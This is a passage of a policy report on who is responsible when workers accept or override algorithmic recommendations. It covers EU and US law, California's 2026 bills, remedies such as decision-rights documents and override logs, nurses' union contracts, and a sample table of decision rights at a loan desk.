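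Under this ruling, whether a decision is automated depends on how people use the score, even if a person signs the decision. The ruling also makes the company that produced the score responsible, and that company's contract with the lender cannot change this. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges departed from the tool in 18 per cent of cases, so their decisions would be hard to call automatic. Clerks in Poland's job centres changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, so the argument that those decisions were automated would be much stronger. A low override rate could therefore become evidence against an employer, even if workers rarely override the score because it is good.

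Article 22 gives rights to the customer, and the worker benefits only indirectly, because a bank that must offer human intervention needs an employee who can actually change the result. A further ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If a loan consultant invents a reason instead, the bank may be breaking the law, so it has an incentive to tell its consultants what the tool did.

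These rights could still change under GDPR amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which would make it easier to justify fully automated decisions as necessary for a contract. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, reported in the summer that the amendments were still under negotiation.

### Refusals of care in the United States

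The United States has no general law like the AI Act, and its rules on human decisions are most developed in health insurance. Since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private plans that use naviHealth, to decide whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

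The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how its rules apply to algorithms. Insurers may use software to help with decisions, but they do not comply if they base a decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. The guidance includes an example almost identical to the naviHealth case. Software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but the insurer cannot end care based on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. The agency proposed further rules on AI later that year but did not adopt them.

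These rules give the physician a strong legal reason to reject an estimate. If the notes show that the patient still needs intravenous antibiotics, the software's prediction of 16 days is irrelevant. The rules help the case manager much less, because they limit the grounds for refusing coverage but do not expressly ban a target for matching the software's estimates. The issue in the Lokken lawsuit is whether UnitedHealth kept its own promises about who makes coverage decisions.

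Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, regulates other insurers in a similar way. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for approval for reasons that require medical judgment, its medical director must review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. California passed a comparable law in 2024. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reported that the law requires a licensed physician or other licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and prohibits insurers from leaving that decision to AI. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) mentions several states with such laws and similar bills in Congress.

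Under these laws, a medical director can approve a claim that the software would refuse, but the laws do less to ensure that directors use this power. An individual review can be very quick, and a director who glances at the file and agrees with the software can truthfully say that the software was not the only basis for the decision. The director is also an employee or contractor of the insurer. Arizona's law gives patients a decision by a named person, but unless the insurer allows that person enough time, the law mainly gives them a duty to review and sign.

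State laws cover only some patients. Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage and for the health plans that many large employers fund themselves. An Arizona retiree with a Medicare Advantage plan therefore depends on the federal rules, not the state's new law.

### California's bill to protect overrides

All these laws put a person into the decision, and none of them expressly protects that person's job. A Californian bill of 2026 would have done so for health workers. AB 2575 passed both houses on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The CalMatters (2026) database of bills lists it as failed, so its supporters would have to start again in the new session. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out what happened to it and to related bills:

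| Bill | Outcome | Effect on workers | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Signed | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to let clinicians use independent judgment | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 503 | Signed | Developers must tell hospitals about a clinical system's intended uses, risks and testing | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Signed | Employers in any industry cannot discipline or dismiss someone on software output alone | 1 July 2027 |
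| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have banned retaliation for overriding, or relying on, clinical AI | – |

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" the output of a clinical AI system, according to the final text on GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation (*AB 2575*, 2026). The bill sensibly protected reliance as well as overrides, because protecting only overrides would have given staff a reason to reject the AI whenever they were unsure. The worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could issue citations and order temporary relief.

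The drafters anticipated that hospitals might write a rule against overriding the AI and then discipline nurses who broke it. Workers would still have had to follow their employer's written procedures, but a policy requiring them to accept the AI's output, or forbidding them to override it, would not have counted as such a procedure.

The bill had many opponents. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* page says that it would have barred a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is only partly accurate. Harm alone would not have removed the protection, but a hospital could still have acted against a worker who did not meet the normal standard of care. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which covered the April version, raised the concern that the bill might shield workers from professional accountability. The final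 version explicitly said that it did not limit the powers of licensing authorities or courts.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely" test was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The bill tried to avoid the need for this expertise by saying that the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard. But suppose a nurse says the hospital dismissed her for overriding a sepsis alert, and the hospital says it dismissed her for neglecting a patient with sepsis. The Commissioner could hardly decide who was right without judging the nurse's care.

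The "solely" test would also have given the nurse weak protection, because a hospital that could point to three late reports would have had another reason for dismissing her. California's courts already use a broader test in discrimination cases, asking whether the unlawful reason was a substantial motivating factor. A new bill with that test and a medical adviser for the Commissioner would answer both of Governor Newsom's objections and protect workers better than the one he vetoed. Newsom commended the vetoed bill's aim and urged legislators to return to it, although he leaves office in January.

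The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have let clinicians ask for a list of all the AI systems in use for patient care, along with each system's known risks, its past performance and a summary of how it produced its outputs. An earlier draft would have required hospitals to tell staff in writing that they may override the AI. The Legislature had removed all of these provisions by the end of August, before the bill reached the governor. SB 503 will require developers to give hospitals much of the same information, but it gives the nurse who has to judge the output no right to see it.

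### What California did enact

AB 1979 was similarly softened. The April draft, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May, required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgment in reviewing it. The California Hospital Association objected in its *AB 1979 Oppose Unless Amended Assembly Floor Alert* that this would create an "accountability mismatch", because the duty fell on the hospital and not on the clinician whose judgment was at issue. The board's next analysis shows that by July the bill required hospitals only to take "reasonable steps" so that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment. The board took a neutral position on this version.

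The hospitals had a point, since no manager can make a doctor think. A hospital can control whether the doctor is free to disagree, so the final wording puts the duty in the right place. Holland & Knight summarises the law under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", which overstates it. The law requires the hospital to leave the clinician able to make the final call, but it doesn't require anyone to check that she does.

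A nurse with 40 patients who must write a page for each override might argue that she cannot exercise judgment. It is unclear whether "reasonable steps" include lowering her caseload, or who would bring the case. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), gives medical boards power over physicians who break the law, and lets licensing boards seek a court order where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that pressures its nurses to follow the software fits neither description well, and the law sets up no complaint procedure for them. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented AB 1979 and AB 2575 as a pair that would defend nurses' professional judgment, but AB 2575, the one a nurse could have enforced herself, did not become law.

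SB 947 may prove more useful to her, and it also covers workers outside health care. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. More exactly, it requires a person to corroborate the software's output with other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' reviews or the work itself. If a dashboard flags a nurse for a late dose, her manager will have to look into what happened before disciplining her, and may learn that she was helping a colleague in an emergency. The law protects workers less when other evidence is easy to find. Amber Lynch, a naviHealth case manager, missed both her length-of-stay goal and some filing deadlines, and in a case like hers the employer could point to the deadlines.

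California law already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a California State Assembly analysis of AB 2575. The bill would also have stopped the company from escaping all liability by calling a health worker's failure to override the system a superseding cause. Juries could still have given the worker part of the blame. Because the bill was vetoed, a company can still try to put the whole blame on the worker.

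An older provision of California's health and safety code forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain or report concerns about the quality of care. A nurse who thinks a system is dangerous is therefore safer from retaliation if she reports its faulty alerts in writing than if she quietly overrides them one by one, unless a union contract also protects overrides.

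## Ways to settle responsibility and protect good overrides

A nurse's written report of a faulty alert helps only if it reaches somebody who can change the system or switch it off. Few laws require employers to name that person, but any employer could do so now. The same is true of most other remedies for unclear roles and distorted choices. Researchers have tested few of these remedies directly, so the case for them rests mainly on experiments about related questions and on what went wrong at workplaces that lacked them.

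### Who may accept, change, stop and explain

When Jeremy Korst asked senior leaders who was accountable for AI, most had not thought about it. They have to think about it when they write a decision-rights document, which lists, for each kind of decision, who may accept the AI recommendation, who may change the result, who may stop the system and who explains the outcome to the person affected.

The employer has to assign responsibility for each decision, not for a job title or a whole system, because one workflow can contain several decisions. In ITPro's example, an AI agent that handles invoices might settle a small discrepancy itself but send an unusual one to a person, along with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details would go through a separate check outside the agent's control. If the company labelled the whole workflow "human approved", nobody could tell these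 three cases apart.

The employer then names the person who holds each right and checks that they have the access and time to use it. Next, it compares who holds the rights with who is held responsible for the outcomes. Anyone held responsible for an outcome without any right over it is in the same position as the German loan consultants, and the employer should either give them a right over it or stop holding them responsible.

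The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, proposed a similar exercise on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes how a hospital or practice asks what the AI does, what evidence shows that it can do it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible. Responsibility depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These are nearly the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for fair accountability, so the framework is a good start. But it is not binding, and each hospital still has the awkward task of naming the people responsible.

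The AMA also wants an AI system's authority to change as evidence about it accumulates. A division of rights that suited last year's software may not suit this year's, since workers need stronger reasons to override a better AI. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports a related AMA policy from June, which calls for audits of clinical review tools every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Those are also sensible times to rewrite the document.

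The right to stop the system needs the most care. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that having a "human in the loop" works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. According to their summary, reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they propose community-owned bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and they would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Their diagnosis fits the Polish job centres, but it's too sweeping for Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, where staff caught many of the wrong scores. But those staff could only work around the fault one family at a time, while somebody with the power to suspend the score could have protected every family at once.

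A workable version lets any worker pause a single case and obliges the system's owner to investigate when, for example, three workers report the same fault. The employer should also rehearse suspending the software, because staff may no longer be able to do the work without it, which would make a suspension impossible in practice. When Hurricane Helene cut the power at Mission Hospital in North Carolina for several days in 2024, the staff went back to paper charts, a nurse there told Healthcare Brew (*Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*).

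If the named owner's bonus depends on the savings from the AI system, the owner has the most to lose by stopping it, so somebody outside the department should have the power to stop it too. The owner also has to be human, because managers at firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts checked an "AI employee" less carefully.

### Reasons a worker can pass on

The German consultants invented reasons because the ones on their screens made no sense to them. A useful explanation has to give the facts that decided the case, in words the customer can check, and what would have changed the result. Instead of "unstable financial situation", the screen could show that loan repayments would take 45 per cent of the applicant's €2,000 monthly income and that the bank's limit is 40 per cent. The consultant could then tell her that the new loan would add €400 a month to the €500 she already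 pays, and that a smaller or longer loan at €300 a month would be within the limit.

The bank has to keep the data, rules and recommendation behind each decision as they stood at the time, so that employees can still explain the decision later. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight says that when a member challenges an old denial, most US health insurers can show that somebody looked at it, but far fewer can produce this kind of record. Knight was writing for CureIS Healthcare, which sells a product in this field, but the point still holds, because an employee asked in June about a refusal in March cannot explain it from June's data.

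The best evidence that explanations help workers who cannot override comes from Mayer and colleagues' study of seed sorters, whose clients came back to complain when an explanation was useless. The loan customers rarely came back, so a bank would have to seek out this feedback, for instance by asking a few refused applicants each month whether they understood the reason and what they did next.

Explanations can also mislead, as citations did in Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians. The bank can test a stated reason by changing that fact alone and running the case again. If the applicant's repayments are changed to 35 per cent of her income and the software still refuses her, the stated reason was incomplete or wrong. If the reason still doesn't make sense, the consultant needs permission to say "I don't know, and I will find out", which the masking consultants clearly felt they did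 not have.

### A channel for missing facts

Branch managers who knew that a bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster had few ways to tell the software. A channel for such facts would first show the worker everything the AI has already used. If she knows something relevant that isn't listed, she would enter it with some proof, such as a letter from the insurer. The software would run the case again if it could use the fact. Otherwise, the case would go to a person with the authority to decide it.

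The list of inputs matters as much as the form, since people in the demand-forecasting experiment made smaller errors once they knew which inputs the algorithm had used. The channel lets through overrides based on a specific fact and slows down those based on a general impression. The German lenders that HIIG interviewed already have part of this channel, since they send unclear cases to a risk analyst.

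Some workers will use the channel to favor applicants they like. An officer can usually find some fact that the software lacks, such as that the applicant coaches a football team. A fact should count only if it changes the chance of repayment, and the bank can find out over time which kinds do. Applicants who don't know what to mention are a harder problem. A shy customer won't bring up the flood that a confident one would, so the worker has to ask everyone whether the form leaves out anything about their situation.

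### Logs that include the acceptances

An employer that records only overrides misses the mistakes workers make by accepting wrong advice. In the example of 1,000 cases, if the worker overrides whenever she has doubts, the log contains her 90 wrong overrides but none of her 40 wrong acceptances. If the employer also reviews a random 85 of her 850 acceptances, it should find about four of the 40 mistakes. At that rate, a year of reviews is enough to show where the mistakes cluster.

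Asking workers for reasons when they accept AI advice, as well as when they override it, also affects which they choose. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a benign cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. If she accepts the alert, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient and carry the liability if the AI was right.

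Requiring paperwork for a small sample of acceptances does little to lower the override threshold. In the earlier example, half a unit of paperwork for each override raised the worker's threshold from 0.33 to 0.50. If the employer also requires the same paperwork for one acceptance in ten, the threshold falls only to 0.48. If it instead asks for written reasons at the same rate for overrides and acceptances, and picks the cases after she has decided, the paperwork no longer affects her choice and her threshold returns to 0.33.

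The employer would then lose the reasons for most overrides, which are the reasons it can learn most from. A fair compromise is for workers to choose a reason with one click for every override (new fact, wrong data, unusual case, unlawful, other) and write a full reason for a random sample of all decisions. Kentucky's bail judges could depart from a recommendation with a few words, so the burden can be that light.

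Someone then has to check whether the worker or the AI was right. A resolution that the AMA received in April 2026 called for regular meetings, as often as weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. Reviewing all of them is right, because that includes patients whose doctors agreed with the AI. When a decision leaves no outcome to check, such as refusing a loan, an experienced colleague can decide the case again without seeing the AI's recommendation. Alternatively, the bank can approve a small random share of borderline refusals and see who repays. The second method is more reliable but loses the bank some money.

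Logs are more useful for correcting the system than for ranking staff. Knight points out that if reviewers keep reversing the same type of recommendation, a rule, a data source or the model probably needs to change. One worker's record is too short to judge them by. Someone who was right in 30 of 50 overrides in a year has a true rate anywhere between about 46 and 74 per cent, so the employer can't tell whether they do better than a coin toss. To learn which types of reason are reliable, the employer has to pool records across many colleagues.

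*Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* (INSEAD Knowledge) is the closest thing to a field report on this remedy. The article, from the business school INSEAD, summarises a study of clinicians using AI for medical imaging in Danish hospitals. One radiology department used the AI as a second reader and encouraged its clinicians to note where they differed from it and discuss the patterns together. The researchers count this among the successful cases, where responsible use grew along with understanding. The summary gives no figures and doesn't define success, and a department with time for such discussions may also be better run in other ways that explain the result.

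### No targets for agreement

The Danish organisations that succeeded also "did not mandate compliance". Dropping agreement targets like naviHealth's is the easiest remedy here, since the employer only has to stop doing something. It has to remove agreement rates from appraisals, bonuses and dashboards, then look for other measures that have the same effect. A target for average length of stay or cases closed per hour can push staff towards the AI's recommendation without measuring agreement.

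No trial has compared similar teams with and without an agreement target, so the evidence comes from former employees' accounts and from calculations showing that even a perfect case manager would miss a tight target by chance in some years. Banning these targets also would not stop the advice from influencing decisions. Albright found that a recommendation with no target attached changed judges' decisions considerably.

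Employers who want consistent decisions can occasionally give the same file to two members of staff, compare their answers and discuss the differences. This measures whether similar people get similar treatment, whereas a target for agreement with the software also rewards staff for repeating its mistakes.

A target for more overrides would be just as bad as one for fewer. If an AI is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, a worker who overrides it only for good and specific reasons will approve about 98 per cent of its advice, and one with only vague doubts ought to approve everything. Very high approval rates may still be a sign of trouble in many offices. Janet Bastiman, chief data scientist at Napier AI, told ITPro that an override rate near zero is "a red flag, not a success metric", and Daria Hvizdalova suspects a rubber stamp when people approve 99 per cent of what the AI proposes.

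An employer can better test whether a worker is paying attention by slipping in a few AI recommendations it knows are wrong, and stopping them before they reach a customer. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag.

### Judging how people decided

A manager who judges loan officers by results may rate one with ten defaults below a colleague who turned away 40 good customers, even if the first made better decisions. She can instead judge how they made their decisions. She takes a sample of files from both officers, removes any sign of how each loan turned out, and asks a reviewer what the officer knew, whether he gave a specific reason that bears on repayment, and whether he sought a second opinion in a close case. An officer judged this way has no reason to fear blame for a well-argued override that turns out badly.

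Experiments only partly support this idea. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to someone whose views they don't know. But in Le and Kunz's warranty experiment, complacency did less harm when the company judged people on results instead of procedure, and RAND likewise sees a benefit in holding people accountable for accuracy.

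These findings conflict less than they seem to. Participants judged on procedure could satisfy it without thinking, whereas the reviewer in the example assesses how good the reasoning was. The danger is that this review also becomes a procedure that officers can satisfy without thinking. Once they learn what reviewers like, they will write it, and after a year every file may contain a specific reason that bears on repayment. The best defence is to keep judging results as well, but for groups of cases. If the overrides that reviewers praise don't turn out better than the ones they criticise, the reviewers are rewarding well-written reasons rather than good decisions.

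On 9 November 2026, AMA delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws that shield physicians from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable instead of the physician.

This would correct the bias that the mock-jury experiments found, but it could go too far. A tool can be wrong about one patient without being defective, so a doctor who accepted its wrong answer might still be blamed, while one who rejected a right answer would not. In the earlier table, the worker who faced blame only for accepting wrong advice overrode the tool on weak doubts. Protecting careful acceptance and careful rejection equally, as California's vetoed bill tried to do for employees, avoids this.

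### Splitting the cases instead

All these remedies assume that a person should be able to overrule the AI. The alternative is for the employer to assign some kinds of cases entirely to the AI and others entirely to people, so that neither overrides the other.

Advocates of letting AI work alone have strong evidence about accuracy. In several trials, AI alone has done better than professionals who could consult the same AI. In August 2026, University of Pennsylvania researchers and two co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors or doctor-AI teams in the thinking parts of medicine (quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*). They expect the gap to widen because doctors who rely on AI lose skills. The co-authors, investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the AI health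 company Curai, may both profit if hospitals agree. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts the finding for complex medical reasoning but notes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

Dividing cases between the AI and workers makes responsibility much clearer. The company answers for the cases the AI decides, and each worker answers for her own. On the AI's cases, she doesn't have to worry about overriding it or fill in a form, and no manager can blame her for signing them. She also has more time for each of her own cases. If a desk has 50 staff hours for 1,000 files, each file gets three minutes, but if people handle only 200 of them, each of those gets 15.

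Whether accuracy improves depends on which files go to people. In the earlier example, the AI made 40 errors on the 800 regular incomes, and overriding it only for the 200 irregular ones cut total errors from 100 to 78. Giving those 200 files entirely to people would bring the total below 78 if they got fewer than 38 wrong, an error rate below 19 per cent. The AI's error rate on those files was 30 per cent. People might well do that with five times as long for each file.

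The drawback of the split is that nobody will now act on the worker's doubts about the 800, of which 24 were justified and 76 were false. Ignoring them loses nothing overall if a wrong acceptance and a wrong override are equally bad. But if a wrong acceptance is more than about three times as bad, the doubts were worth acting on. The split also loses every fact that only a person could have learned.

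Splitting cases between the AI and staff also doesn't settle who explains a decision, as the German bank's customers found. Junior staff may never learn to judge hard cases if the software takes all the easy ones. Once no person reviews the AI's cases, errors in them can go unnoticed for years unless the employer keeps checking a random sample.

A split is still better for routine decisions on shared evidence, provided that mistakes are easy to reverse and somebody audits a sample. Most desks also need protected overrides, because they handle cases in which the person affected knows something that isn't in the file.

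### What nurses' unions have won

Few employers have adopted these remedies unprompted, and many of the examples so far come from union contracts in US hospitals. In a survey of 2,300 members that National Nurses United published in 2024, 40 per cent said they could not override algorithms' predictions about patient outcomes, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024).

Nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike on 12 January 2026, partly over AI. Gothamist's *Striking NYC nurses reach tentative contract agreements at Mt. Sinai and Montefiore* reports the terms at two hospital systems from union and contract documents. Schreiber's *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article, attacks the deal at a third system but quotes its wording. Some other employers have conceded more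 than these, and some less. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for talks with an academic union, is at the weak end of the range.

| Employer | What the terms provide | The union's power |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Hospital, 2024 | No AI without the union's approval | Veto |
| Montefiore, 2026 | Staff may use clinical judgment to override AI's patient care decisions | Each nurse's right to override |
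| NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026 | A nurse who disagrees with AI may use clinical judgment; if AI directly reduces staff, both sides "meet and discuss, in good faith" | Right to override, and talks about jobs |
| Mount Sinai, 2026 | Notice before new technology that affects nursing practice | Advance warning |
| Harvard, 2026 | The university uses AI "in its sole discretion" | A committee that hears concerns |

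A right to override AI does not protect a worker's job, as layoffs at Montefiore soon showed. When nurses returned from their strike in February, 12 of them in a department that argues with insurers over coverage had to start using software from a company called Datavant. One of the 12, Marilyn Shuler, said in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that they thought the software was there to clear the backlog from the strike. On 28 May all 12 received letters saying their positions would be eliminated in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026).

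In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the nurses' union NYSNA called the layoffs a breach of the new contract, and Shuler asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Shuler later wrote in the Bronx Times, in *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients*, that two doctors and the software had taken over the work and that the layoffs took effect on 1 September. Other reports put the layoffs in July.

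If the hospital is right that the program is nonclinical, the override clause may never have covered it, since the clause concerns patient care decisions. If the union is right, the clause protected the nurses' judgment only while they held those jobs. Either way, an employer can end an override by eliminating the job, so a contract that protects overrides also needs terms about job cuts.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh seem to have drawn that lesson. On 26 October 2026 they ratified a contract, in force until October 2029, with the hospital's first agreement on AI. It covers staffing ratios and clinical judgment, as Goldstein (2026) reports in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*. A minimum number of nurses per patient is easier to enforce than terms on clinical judgment, because anyone can count nurses.

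Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, and an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its staff tried to give workers a say before software arrives. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the 2025 talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The agreement sets up a task force of five union and five management members, and asks more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers to suggest where technology would help. The hardest issue was how early to involve workers. The unions wanted to help define the problem, while management worried about confidentiality and about how many separate parts of the organisation buy technology.

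The task force can share plans, raise concerns and recommend changes, but it can't veto a system. Kochan and colleagues think its success depends on including the executives who make the investment decisions. The agreement grew out of a partnership that began in 1997, which few other employers could copy quickly.

### Decision rights at a loan desk

The table assigns the rights at an invented bank whose software recommends approving or refusing personal loans. The bank combines a split with an override. The software settles clear approvals alone, but a person handles every refusal because the bank's records won't show which refusals were wrong. For the same reason, changing a recommended approval to a refusal takes more authority than changing a recommended refusal to an approval. The bank would replace the job titles with names and base the sums and deadlines on its own costs. If people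 review 40 of 100 daily applications for at least 15 minutes each, the desk needs at least ten staff hours a day. An owner who can't provide those hours should send people fewer cases instead of shortening the reviews.

| Right or duty | Who holds it | How it works | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria and the split | Head of consumer lending, as owner | Reviews both every quarter and after each new version of the software | The criteria, the errors in cases the software settles alone, and enough staff |
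| Accept a recommendation | Software for clear approvals up to €10,000; a loan officer for everything else | At least 15 minutes for each file that reaches a person | The officer: a careful review |
| Add a missing fact | Loan officer | Checks the list of inputs, enters the fact with proof and runs the case again | That the fact is true and new |
| Approve against advice | Loan officer up to €10,000; risk analyst above that or in close cases | One click for the type of reason; the analyst replies within two working days | The reasoning, whether or not the loan defaults |
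| Refuse against advice | Risk analyst | The officer sends the case on with a specific reason | The reasoning |
| Pause one case | Any loan officer | Up to two working days | Giving the reason for the pause |
| Suspend the software | The owner, or the head of risk | Either must investigate the same day if three officers report the same fault; analysts take urgent cases meanwhile | Harm that continues after the reports |
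| Explain the decision | Loan officer | Uses the recorded reasons; if they make no sense, says so and gets an answer from the analyst | Telling the applicant the truth |
| Check the decisions | Audit team outside the lending department | Reviews one in 20 decisions of every kind, without seeing the recommendation or the outcome | Fair reviews, and error rates for each kind of case |
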